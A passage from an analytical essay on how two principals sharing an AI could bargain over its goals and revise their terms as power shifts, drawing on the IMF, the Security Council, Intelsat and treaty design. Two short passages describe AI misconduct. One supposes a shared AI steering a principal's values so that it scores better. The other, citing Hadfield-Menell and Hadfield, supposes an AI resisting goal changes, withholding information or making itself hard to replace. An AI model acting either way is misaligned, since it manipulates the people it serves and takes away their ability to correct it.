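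That defence works when the impatient side has enjoyed more of the early benefits. In the medicine example, neither principal gets anything before year 2, so A would lose influence without having received anything for it. A and B could avoid some of these disputes by dividing what they can and letting each spend its share at its own pace, as the twins do. They would still need a rule for joint choices, and they could agree at the founding that a principal's weight will fall only if that principal has taken more of the benefits early.

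### Which changes the target should follow

If A changes its mind about what to do with its own half of the output, the AI can usually follow at once. Changing a shared setting, such as the level of caution, also affects B, so the AI needs to take more care and consider how A's change of mind came about.

The case for updating the AI's goals is strongest when a principal's values change through reflection. If A has studied the accident record and now wants a caution level of 50 instead of 30, the agreed formula moves the setting from 50 to 60. B would welcome this, so it can hardly object to the formula applying when A's reflection leads the other way. A reasonable test is whether A would have approved beforehand of the process that changed its mind. It might approve of hearing both sides without pressure, for example, but not of spending a month with one side's lobbyists.

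This test may not give a single answer, because A might approve of several ways of reflecting that lead to different conclusions. Even hearing the same arguments in a different order could change A's conclusions. Karnofsky calls estimating what one would endorse after reflection "a major and subjective judgment call", and he was describing a grantmaker judging its own views. B would probably find this harder, since B would have to judge A's views from outside.

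A principal's values may change because new leaders or a new generation take over, even if nobody has been persuaded of anything. The AI could check whether the new leaders took office under rules A already had. If so, they can speak for A, but they also inherit its obligations to B. A new government could ask for a different level of caution under the agreed formula, but it could not declare the formula void.

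That test is weak because a lawful government may still ignore people who have no vote. Millner and Heal give the example of a country with enough oil for several generations, where the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. Later citizens have no voice in the early decisions, and each generation is likely to start again from its own views. Millner and Heal describe what would probably happen without defending it. Carrying weights forward would also be harder to justify here than for the twins. If A's impatient leaders left office after five years, their successors would start with a weight of 5 percent because other people had benefited.

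The shared AI could change what a principal wants. Suppose its developers train it to bring the caution setting as close as possible to what each principal says it wants. With the setting at 50, A and B are each 20 points away from their preferred level. If the AI persuaded A to want 60, the formula would give 65, and each would be only 5 points away. The AI would score much better, even though the setting would be 35 points from what A originally wanted.

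Ignoring every change the AI helped to cause would be too strict, because the AI may have shown A good evidence that a low setting leads to accidents. A better test is whether A would have reached the same view with advisers who had the same evidence but nothing to gain from the change. A could consult such advisers before the setting is changed. This becomes difficult once the shared AI has been in use for many years, because it may have influenced the advisers too.

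A principal could also falsely claim that its values have changed. If A still wants 30 but claims to want 0, the formula gives 35, which is much closer to A's real preference. B can respond by claiming to want 100. The setting then returns to 50, and neither side knows what the other really wants. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems reward such misrepresentation. They can assume that their imaginary delegates are honest, but A and B can't assume that about each other.

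One remedy, which requires at least three principals, is to use the middle answer instead of the average. If the principals want 30, 60 and 70, the setting is 60, and the one who wants 30 gains nothing by claiming to want 0. However, the middle answer ignores how strongly the others feel.

A and B could instead require a principal to act on its new values before they can change the shared AI's goals. If A says it now wants less caution, it would first have to run its domestic AI systems less cautiously for two years and accept the risk of accidents. This would often deter a principal that was bluffing. But a rich bluffer might accept that risk to get a permanent change in the shared setting, and a poor principal that had sincerely changed its mind might lack the resources to wait.

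## Voting weights and quotas that outlived the power behind them

States have long bargained over voting weights. Several international organisations give their members unequal votes, based on which countries were strong when the organisation was founded. Some have adjusted the votes as power shifted, while others still favour the countries that won the Second World War.

### The IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises, assigns each member a quota. The quota sets how much a member must contribute, determines most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow (IMF, 2026). At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, the United States received 31 percent of the quotas. The economist Raymond Mikesell produced a formula to justify the numbers. He later recalled that his superiors at the US Treasury had first told him roughly how the leading countries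 should rank.

The Fund still has a formula, last revised in 2008, but it only guides the talks. China now produces about a sixth of the world's output but has about 6 percent of the votes. The United States has 16.5 percent, less than its share of the world economy, but enough to veto changes to the quotas, which need 85 percent of the total. Amending the Fund's founding articles originally took 80 percent. Members raised that to 85 percent in the 1970s, when the US share was about to fall below 20 percent, so that the United States could give up votes without losing its veto. It would lose the veto today if a reform cut its share by more than 1.5 percentage points.

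In 2010, IMF members agreed to double the quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. The United States would lose only a fraction of a point and keep its veto, but Congress still had to approve the deal. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to a five-year struggle between the president and Congress. The amendment took effect in January 2016, according to the IMF. By then the next review had missed its deadline, as the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors on Progress* records, and it eventually ended without an increase. A party with a veto can therefore hold up a change that barely reduces its share because its politicians disagree with each other.

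The latest completed review, which the Fund's governors approved in December 2023, leaves members' shares unchanged. It raises every quota by 50 percent, although many members would also have supported a realignment, as Context.ph reports. Sub-Saharan Africa got a third seat on the executive board, which grew from 24 to 25 members, according to TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat*. The extra seat gave African countries more of a voice in discussions without giving them more votes.

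Even this increase has been slow to take effect. In May 2026, the IMF gave members another six months to consent (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026), moving the deadline to 15 November (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, 2026). The previous extension also gave more time to members that had still not accepted their increases from the 2010 reform (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025).

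The governors had asked the board to suggest, by June 2025, ways of realigning the shares. By April 2026, members had agreed only on a set of principles for future talks. Under these principles, changes should be gradual, no single review should change shares too much, and the poorest members need protection. The principles also make the board's 2025 membership the reference point for any later change to it. The limit on each review and this reference point, which is something like a frozen baseline, both favour the members that are overrepresented now.

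IMF members have agreed to work on a new quota formula, but the Fund acknowledges that they disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own principles. *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (The Rio Times, October 2026) reported that the Fund was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members.

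Small members already have some protection, because every member gets the same number of basic votes on top of those from its quota. Ethiopia has 0.06 percent of the quotas but 0.09 percent of the votes. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques consider restoring basic votes to their original level and compensating countries whose quota shares would fall.

### The Security Council and the rotten boroughs

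When the UN Security Council started in 1945, five of its eleven members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) had permanent seats and a veto. Changing this takes the support of two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto.

The Security Council has grown only once. By 1963, UN membership had more than doubled, largely because colonies had become independent, and the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the change by 1965, probably because they did not want to offend so many new states over a reform that left their vetoes intact.

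*Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy, 2017) measures how far the Council's permanent seats have since fallen out of line with national power. Japan has outranked France and Britain since roughly the 1970s on a widely used index of national capability. In 2010, Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, compared with 3.2 percent for China and 1.6 percent for Russia. But China alone now pays about 20 percent. It received its seat when it was poor and at war, and only later gained the power to match, so an outdated allocation can become more accurate without anybody changing it.

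Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support each other's claims to permanent seats on the UN Security Council. African states want two permanent seats with the same veto as the existing five permanent members. A third group, which includes Italy and Pakistan, opposes new permanent seats and would add only elected ones. Formal negotiations began in 2009, and in 2024 the UN's members promised reform in their Pact for the Future without setting a date. Those five rarely have to defend their position openly, because the countries that want change cannot agree on what it should be.

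Before 1832, many English towns elected two members of the House of Commons under rights dating from the Middle Ages, and no rule removed those rights if a town declined. In 1831, Old Sarum, a nearly deserted hill with roughly ten voters, still elected two members, while Manchester, with well over 100,000 people, had no member of its own. Landowners controlled many of the declined towns, known as "rotten boroughs", and any reform had to pass a Parliament in which they and their nominees sat.

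In 1785 the prime minister, William Pitt, proposed a £1 million fund to buy out the owners of 36 boroughs, but the Commons refused. When Ireland's parliament merged with Britain's in 1801, the government paid £15,000 for each Irish borough that lost its seats.

The reformers of 1831 offered no money. The House of Lords rejected their bill, and riots broke out in several cities. The Lords passed a new version in 1832 only after the king agreed to create enough new lords to outvote them. The Reform Act abolished 56 boroughs and gave Manchester two seats. Nobody can overrule the permanent members of the Security Council the way the king could overrule the lords who stood to lose from reform.

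### Formulas that take effect by themselves

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, also started with negotiated voting weights. In 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A law usually needed 12 of the 17 votes. Under that rule, Luxembourg could never change the result, because the other five countries could only produce even totals, so they either reached 12 without Luxembourg or fell at least two votes short. Principals who vote on a shared AI's target should therefore check how often each of them could change the result, as well as how many votes each has.

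Germany became by far the most populous member when it reunified in 1990, but it kept the same number of votes as France. Under the Treaty of Nice, which set the numbers before the EU's eastward enlargement, Germany had 29 votes and Poland had 27, although Poland had less than half as many people.

The Lisbon Treaty replaced these numbers with a formula. Most laws now need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has about 19 percent of that population and Poland about 8 percent. When Britain left in 2020, the remaining members' percentages rose automatically, without new talks.

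Every member could have vetoed the Lisbon Treaty, including those that would lose influence. Poland resisted the new voting formula but accepted it in return for a delay. The formula took effect in November 2014, and any member could insist on the old voting rules until March 2017. The three largest states also cannot block a law on population alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four members. A party with a veto may therefore agree to lose influence if the loss is delayed and is part of a larger deal it wants.

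Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill uses as the model for his AGI project, moved from fixed shares to a formula within nine years. Its members began with an interim agreement in 1964 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) and replaced it with definitive terms that took effect in February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

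| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Negotiated: 61% for the US, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany | Each member's share of total use |
| When shares change | When new members join | Every year, and when members join or leave |
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 40% on the board |
| Could the US block a major decision? | Yes, alone | Only with at least three other board members |

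The interim terms protected the United States by capping newcomers' combined shares at 17 percent. Even at that limit, the US share would fall proportionally from 61 percent to only 50.6 percent. But for major decisions, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent. After a 60-day deadlock, 8.5 percent was enough for some decisions, just more than Britain's 8.4 percent.

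The interim agreement also required the members to negotiate a replacement, with the aim of having it in force by January 1970. They were three years late, and the old terms stayed in force in the meantime. (Whether a bargain should set dates for its own review is the subject of the next section.)

Under Intelsat's definitive terms, the members recalculated their shares every March from the previous six months of use. The operating agreement, in a copy published by the Government of Malta, measures use by the fees each member owed, so a member could not increase its share for free by pretending to need more capacity. Members whose shares rose also had to pay those whose shares fell, based on the value of Intelsat's assets. Members that lost votes therefore received some money, unlike the owners of the English boroughs.

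The US share of Intelsat fell a long way. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put it at 19 percent in 1996, still the largest of any member. The share could also rise again. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports that Comsat, the company that held the US share, gained about two points in a single year.

Intelsat's accurate voting weights did not make it permanent. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes how rival satellite systems appeared in the 1980s. By 2000, Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in the same type of orbit. Congress passed a law that year requiring Intelsat's privatisation, and private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005.

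### Lipscy's explanation

Lipscy thinks the speed of change depends on members' outside options. A dissatisfied member that can easily get what it wants elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave, so the organisation has to adjust or lose it. If the alternatives are poor, the threat isn't credible and the old terms can survive for decades. This is close to the least-change rule, under which A and B keep their terms until one of them would do better by leaving.

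Lipscy's best evidence comes from comparing the IMF with the World Bank, which lends for development. Both came out of the Bretton Woods conference, are based in Washington and weight their members' votes. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, an article that preceded the book, Lipscy uses these similarities to isolate the effect of what each organisation does. Countries can get development aid from many sources, but a rival to the IMF would need to monitor the whole world's finances and provide large sums at short notice. It would also need enough members to give it political cover when it imposed unpopular conditions on borrowers.

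Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked only fifth in IMF votes in 1980, according to Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. In the 1980s, Japanese officials threatened to withhold money from the IMF and the World Bank unless Japan got a larger role. They succeeded much faster at the World Bank, where Japan became the second-largest shareholder in the mid-1980s. Japan reached second place in the IMF, level with Germany, only in the early 1990s. The comparison is persuasive because the same country made much the same complaint to two similar organisations at about the same time.

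Lipscy also compares the votes of seven large economies in the IMF with their shares of world output. More than half a century after the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan still had fewer votes relative to their output than the other four, which had been on the winning side. He finds no such advantage for founding members in the EU Council.

China fits the theory less well. It has had plenty of alternatives to the World Bank, including its own state banks, but it has only about 6 percent of the Bank's votes, about the same as its share in the IMF. Outside options may let a member demand more without guaranteeing that it gets more.

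The timing of Intelsat's reform is another difficulty, because the members tied their shares to use in 1973, but Katkin dates serious private competition to the late 1980s. Lipscy could reply that members were already looking for alternatives. The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own satellite organisation in 1971, and France and West Germany were building satellites together. But France and West Germany needed an American rocket, and the United States agreed to launch their satellites only if they would not compete commercially with Intelsat.

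A broader objection is that strong members can limit the alternatives available to others. In 1997, Japan proposed an Asian fund to help countries in financial crises, but dropped the plan after the United States and the IMF opposed it. The IMF therefore lacks a rival partly because of American power, as well as because the work is difficult. Similarly, a principal of a shared AI that wanted to preserve old terms could try to keep its partners from obtaining chips or training their own models.

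When members have good alternatives, the theory also allows that the organisation may either adjust or lose members and decline. Lipscy describes how the United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the mid-1980s because members that paid much less routinely outvoted it. Serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. Principals sharing an AI would care a great deal whether their arrangement adjusted or lost members.

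### Building an alternative

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) shows how a dissatisfied member can act without leaving an institution. China proposed the bank in 2013, while the IMF's 2010 reform was still awaiting approval by Congress. It opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany and France, although the United States had discouraged its allies from joining. China stayed in both the IMF and the World Bank.

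With the AIIB, China chose an area where competition was relatively easy. The bank lends for roads, power lines and other infrastructure, as the World Bank and several regional banks already did. Lipscy cites it in the Stanford interview as an example of a rising power gaining influence peacefully, and thinks the United States should cooperate with such banks.

Countries have found it harder to replace the IMF. China and its neighbours have a joint emergency fund, and Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have another, but a member of either can borrow only part of its allowance without an IMF programme. The funds give their members some insurance but depend on the IMF, whose voting weights many of those members want to change.

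China has about 26 percent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it initiated. The bank's most important decisions take 75 percent, so China has the same kind of veto that the United States has in the IMF. A party that complains about outdated weights may want different weights rather than equal ones, and its partners might remember this before they accept its new system as fairer.

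Congress approved the 2010 IMF reform in December 2015, shortly before the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened. The new bank may have strengthened the case for approval, but the reform had been under discussion for years, and the two institutions do different work. The timing alone is weak evidence that building an alternative won China a better position in the IMF.

### Applying these cases to A and B

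The IMF and Intelsat both had formulas for voting weights, but only Intelsat's took effect automatically. If A and B write a formula into their bargain but still require a vote to apply it, whichever of them is about to lose influence can keep the old weights.

They also need to choose what the formula measures. Suppose A and B each account for half the use of a shared AI, and A moves a third of its work to a system of its own. If total use was 100, A's use falls from 50 to about 33 while B's stays at 50, so Intelsat's rule would change the split between A and B from 50/50 to 40/60. If the new system had raised A's fallback, a fresh bargain would instead increase A's share, making the split 60/40 after the mild shift.

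A formula based on use therefore gives A no reason to build a rival system just to get better terms, but it also gives A less reason to stay as its own system improves. The EU's population formula avoids both effects, because a member's population has little to do with how well it could do outside the EU. A population formula would make sense for a shared AI only if the principals cared about representing people equally, and a company has no population.

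A veto is less of an obstacle if its holder will accept a loss on reasonable terms. Poland accepted one in return for more time, and Intelsat's members did so in return for money. A and B could likewise pay the principal whose share falls, or phase in the change over several periods. Either would leave them better off than keeping the terms unchanged until the stronger principal walked out. But if the holder wants to keep the veto itself, as the permanent members of the Security Council do, the others may be unable to offer enough to change its mind.

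The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and demanding change). Exit has a mixed record as a way to gain more say in an institution. In 1926, the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave Germany a permanent seat on its council and offered Brazil and Spain only "semi-permanent" seats that depended on re-election. Both announced they would leave. Spain changed its mind, while Brazil left for good without getting a permanent seat.

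Members have had more success by staying in and threatening to withhold contributions. Japan did this with money in the 1980s, and the United States got better voting rules in the International Fund for Agricultural Development by threatening to withdraw its funding. A principal that supplies a shared AI with chips or data could use the same tactic, and its partners would struggle to tell this from hold-up. Manchester had no such contribution to withhold from Parliament and could not leave Britain, so its reformers needed mass support and, eventually, a king willing to overrule the Lords.

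### Why a shared AI might be different

All these organisations changed slowly because their members' power did too. Intelsat's annual recalculation was unusually fast, while the IMF took more than five years to carry out a reform its members had already accepted. Even an annual review might be too slow for a shared AI. Suppose A's fallback rises steadily from 20 to 60 over twelve months while the terms stay at 50/50. It passes 50 after nine months, so A would be better off outside for the three months before the review.

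Membership also did much less to make anyone powerful. China grew rich mainly through its own investment and trade rather than its IMF votes. The closest parallel to a shared AI is early Intelsat, where a member's share could affect its technical capability. When bids were comparable, the managers tried to award contracts roughly in proportion to members' quotas, so the country with the most votes could also expect the most work for its satellite industry.

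Intelsat's interim terms limited this advantage by giving every member free use of inventions from most of the joint contracts, but only for Intelsat's own system. Principals could copy that rule for a shared AI, but they would have trouble enforcing it because a better way to train models, unlike a satellite part, could help a principal in almost anything it does.

The members of these bodies also kept most of their independent strength, unlike a principal that has closed its own AI programme. Brazil, for example, still had its army and economy after it left the League.

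States also exert influence outside formal votes. Lipscy notes that the United States has informal influence over the IMF beyond its formal share, and Japan complained that it missed private discussions because it had no permanent seat on the Security Council. Informal influence can offset outdated weights or worsen their effects. An AI that applied its principals' weights exactly would leave less room for such influence, so a principal with too small a weight would be at a disadvantage in every decision.

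## Locking the bargain in or reviewing it at intervals

The members of Intelsat recalculated their votes every year, while the permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their vetoes since 1945. A and B have to decide where their own bargain should fall between these extremes. They can lock it in by making the terms impossible or very hard to change, or they can include a review clause that sets when and how either of them may reopen the terms.

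### Why lock the terms in

Lock-in protects whichever principal is going to weaken. B can close its AI programme, or watch A grow, without fearing that A will use its new strength to reopen the terms. This also removes B's reason to seize the system early. But lock-in works only if something holds A to the terms. If A can ignore a clause that forbids renegotiation, the commitment problem remains.

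The principal that weakens may also be the one that started out strong. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee. The quotas also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African states, whose production was growing rapidly, wanted terms that could change. The exporters solved this by limiting how long the agreement would last, and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Permanent terms would have protected Brazil at the expense of the newer producers.

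Another argument for lock-in is that it removes the reward for building threats. If there are no more talks, A gains nothing from the reserve programme in the arming game unless it makes A strong enough to leave. However, permanent terms raise the stakes of the first talks. With a discount factor of 0.9, an advantage of 10 points per period is worth 10 if the terms last one period and 100 if they last forever. A and B might then put ten times as much into threats before they sign. Lock-in helps most if they can sign before either has had time to build threats.

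Lock-in also preserves deals that both sides like because they don't know who will come out ahead. In Forethought's example, two rival powers have even chances of winning 10,000 units, and they agree to take 5,000 each. Suppose they also agree to renegotiate later, when each will get the least it would accept plus half of any surplus. The table shows how much they would lose from this review, depending on what they have learned by then. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that each power would value as highly as the deal if it didn't know which of them would lead.

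| Leader's chance of winning at the review | New split | Value to each power at the founding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000/5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989/3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560/440 | 2,052 |
| 100% | 10,000/1 | 100 |

A review does little harm while the race is still open, but it destroys nearly all the insurance once somebody has won. The powers could avoid this by excluding the division of resources from the review, and they could still reconsider other terms, such as how they inspect each other's systems.

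### Longer deals take longer to make

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to agree on one of many possible deals before they can worry about cheating. He models the talks as a waiting contest in which each state prefers a different deal and both lose something every day until one gives in. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. States that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, because they lose more when cooperation ends, but they also have more reason to hold out for the deal they prefer.

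Suppose A and B are considering only two deals, 55/45 and 45/55, and each period is a year. The deals differ by 10 points for each principal, and either would yield the usual surplus of 60. If neither gives in at once, Fearon's formula for the average wait, where *r* is the yearly discount rate, is

10 / [*r* × (60 − 10)]

A and B wait two years on average at a discount rate of 10 percent, and four years at 5 percent. They would wait less if the benefits of cooperating lasted only a limited time, because they would gain less by holding out. The model's weak point is its assumption that A and B cannot simply agree on 50/50. Fearon acknowledges that there is no clear theoretical answer once compromises are possible, although long delays can still occur if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal.

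*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested the idea on a random sample of agreements. States took twice as long to negotiate agreements without a time limit as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. This supports Fearon, though states may put time limits on the kinds of agreement that are easier to reach. A long delay would be especially harmful for rivals already racing to build AI, since they would keep racing while they talked.

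A deadline for the talks themselves can help negotiators reach agreement if they believe it will hold. Fearon notes that the Kennedy Round of trade talks produced its key concessions in 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let such a deadline pass three times.

### Why review the terms

The most obvious reason for reviewing the bargain is that A and B know too little when they sign it. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, distinguishes several kinds of ignorance about a world with advanced AI. The parties may know the possible outcomes but not which will occur. They may be unable to list the outcomes at all, or they may foresee one without understanding what it would be like. Conditional terms can handle the first problem, but the others are reasons to leave some decisions until later.

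Koremenos studied 234 randomly chosen agreements and found that states usually give them a limited life, especially when the gains might shift unpredictably. *The Continent of International Law* reports that over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a limited life. Permanent agreements are not necessarily more serious. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements, which expired, required more of their members than the permanent but vague convention against racial discrimination.

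Experience is not always informative, though. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* finds that uncertainty about who will gain from an agreement favours a limited term and renegotiation, while random variation in the results makes them less attractive. If A's benefits from the shared AI vary a lot from year to year, a review after one good year might lead the parties to correct an imbalance that doesn't exist. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, adds that states use limited terms less when such terms are costly and more when the states are risk-averse.

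A's and B's values may also change. An agreed formula can handle many of these changes, but they will need a review when one of them starts to care about something the founding terms don't cover. For example, A's citizens might come to think that the AI should consider the welfare of animals, although the terms cover only people.

People who had no say in the bargain will also live under it. Thomas Jefferson raised this objection to permanent laws in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not ruin it for those who follow. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that long. He thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal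 representation could prevent a majority from using it.

Madison replied in February 1790 that the living also inherit improvements, and may owe something in return. Later generations would benefit, for instance, if a country borrowed to win its independence. He also thought that with expiry dates, people would fight over what should replace the old laws, property would lose value as the date approached, and the country might have no government if nobody agreed on a new one in time.

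Madison's worries about expiry are much weaker if the old terms stay in force until the parties replace them. But then Jefferson's complaint applies again, because whoever benefits from the old terms can refuse to change them. A and B could reduce both problems by keeping the old terms for a limited time, such as two years, and then letting an arbitrator choose between their final proposals.

The last reason for a review is that pressure can build until the bargain breaks. After the strong shift, A must either accept a loss under the locked 50/50 split or break the lock. A review lets B concede enough to keep A in, but only if it happens before A leaves. A would have the same leverage without a review clause if it could credibly threaten to leave.

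### Truces and agreements on principle

John Rawls, whose original position Binmore adapted, explains in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why some settlements fail when power shifts. He compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposing aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would currently be unwise, but would pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. His example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either side would have abandoned toleration after becoming dominant.

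Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles for their own moral reasons. A Catholic and a Protestant might each conclude from their own faith that nobody should force belief on others. Neither would have a reason to abandon toleration when their church grew. Rawls uses stability under such shifts in power to test whether a society has a real consensus or just a truce.

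By that test, a 50/50 split that A and B reached through Nash's rule is a truce. They settled on 50 because each had a fallback of 20, and that reason disappears when A's fallback rises to 40. If they instead chose 50/50 because they think people who build something together should share it equally, that reason still holds after A grows. A may still be tempted to leave, but leaving would mean giving up a principle.

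Rawls was writing about citizens who grow up under shared institutions, and rival governments have much less in common. A government can also claim to hold a principle it does not, and its partners may find out only when keeping to it goes against that government's interests. But Rawls thought that a truce could develop into a consensus as people saw that it worked and came to trust each other. This is a reason for A and B to start with a modest agreement and make more of it permanent later. They may also find some principles easier to agree on than others. For example, both might sincerely reject using the shared AI to sabotage each other but accept the split of its benefits only as a truce.

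### How often to review

A simple model shows what the best interval depends on. Each review costs the principals *K* points, which includes the negotiators' time and any preparations for the talks. Between reviews, the terms fit less well as circumstances change, and the yearly cost of this mismatch grows by *g* points each year. If reviews are *T* years apart, the mismatch costs *gT*/2 per year on average and the reviews cost *K*/*T* per year. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

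*T* = √(2*K*/*g*)

| | *K* | *g* | Best interval | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 1 | 4 years | 4 |
| Power shifts sixteen times faster | 8 | 16 | 1 year | 16 |
| Arming makes each review more expensive | 32 | 1 | 8 years | 8 |

The principals don't have to get the interval exactly right. In the starting case, reviewing every two or eight years instead of every four would raise the cost from 4 to 5 per year. But if power begins to shift sixteen times faster and they keep reviewing every four years, the cost is 34 per year, compared with 16 at the best interval. Fast progress in AI could make a reasonable interval far too long.

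The model treats the cost of arming as fixed, but principals will probably spend more to prepare for talks whose results will last longer. Suppose each review costs 8 plus another 6 for every year the new terms will last. A review every four years then costs 32, as in the last row of the table. But the best interval is still four years, not eight, because waiting longer spreads only the fixed 8 over more years. The other 6 per year stays the same whatever the interval.

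The model also assumes that a mismatch wastes something. When A and B divide a fixed 100 points, A loses exactly what B gains from out-of-date shares. Only losses to the two combined belong in *g*, such as more expensive enforcement or a target that no longer suits either principal. The model also leaves out sudden breaks. A might have a mild grievance for years and then leave in the month its fallback passes 50. Principals could allow an early review when a fallback passes an agreed level, though A might then try to reach that level on purpose.

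Finally, the model leaves out what B does before a review. If B expects to lose a great deal at the next review and can still seize the system, the scheduled date may prompt B to seize it first.

### When the review date arrives

Forethought suggests that rival powers could negotiate in stages. Their first deal would cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and they would commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if they misjudged the first deal, or if their values or ways of making decisions changed. MacAskill's plan for a temporary AGI treaty, with a deadline for permanent arrangements, has a similar structure.

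Forethought sees two dangers in letting a deal expire and then renegotiating it. If one power has pulled ahead by then, the insurance the first deal provided is lost. Both powers may also race for a better bargaining position as the first deal nears its end, which could make it collapse early.

Forethought's example of a staged agreement is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and Forethought thinks the review may have made the treaty possible. When the 30 years ended in 1991, no party asked for the review conference, and the treaty stayed in force because it had no expiry date. Under the treaty, nothing a country does in Antarctica while it is in force can strengthen that country's claim to territory. This works like a frozen baseline, and it gave countries little reason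 to build up a presence before the review. A shared AI would be a harder case, because it would be far more valuable than anything the signatories could easily extract from Antarctica.

A review can also lock a bargain in. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That meant the states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand faster disarmament in return for each extension.

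The outcome of a renegotiation depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on the economist Oliver Hart's work to argue that a first contract sets the terms on which the parties will bargain over the next one. O'Keefe suggests using the first contract to protect a party that may weaken, by imposing a heavy penalty on the stronger party if they fail to agree. The table applies this to A and B.

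| What happens if talks fail | New split after the mild shift | New split after the strong shift |
|---|---|---|
| The old terms lapse | 60/40 | 75/25 |
| The old terms lapse, and A pays B 10 per period | 50/50 | 65/35 |
| The old terms stay in force, and nobody can leave | 50/50 | 50/50 |

After the mild shift, a payment of 10 from A to B would reduce A's fallback from 40 to 30 and raise B's from 20 to 30, so they would bargain as equals. After the strong shift, the payment would have to be 25. B has no reason to sabotage the talks to collect the money, because it still does better with an agreement. But the arrangement requires someone who can make A pay after it has left.

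Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly concerned with bargaining between an AI and its designers. A highly strategic AI might resist a change to its goals until its designers "buy it out", much as an employer might pay a worker to accept a new contract. If it expected a change, it might withhold information to keep its original goals, or make itself harder to replace. They suggest that an AI might accept correction more readily if its designers made it uncertain about its goals and had it learn about them from people. A and B would need something similar, because a review clause is useless if the AI keeps pursuing the old terms after they agree on new ones.

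### Legal tools

O'Keefe surveys five ways existing contracts defer decisions while limiting the later choices. The simplest is an option. A could pay B now for the right to buy 5 points of B's share at a fixed price within ten years. This lets A wait for more information, but A can only take the offer or leave it. An option to start a review would be more flexible.

Courts sometimes release parties from a contract when circumstances change drastically, but the test is strict. In one standard legal example, war closes the Suez Canal, and a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran has to travel 13,000 miles instead of 10,000, but the shipper still has to deliver at the agreed price. International law has a similar doctrine for treaties, *rebus sic stantibus*, but according to a source O'Keefe quotes, nobody has ever used it successfully in court. The doctrine applies only to changes the parties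 did not foresee. A and B expect power to shift, so they could hardly rely on it when that happens.

A and B could instead write standards, such as a duty to use "best efforts" to keep the AI available to both of them. Courts can give such words meaning when an industry has established practices. An American court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because publishers knew what that involved. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure their efforts against. There are no established practices for sharing a powerful AI, so A and B would have to spell out more of what they meant.

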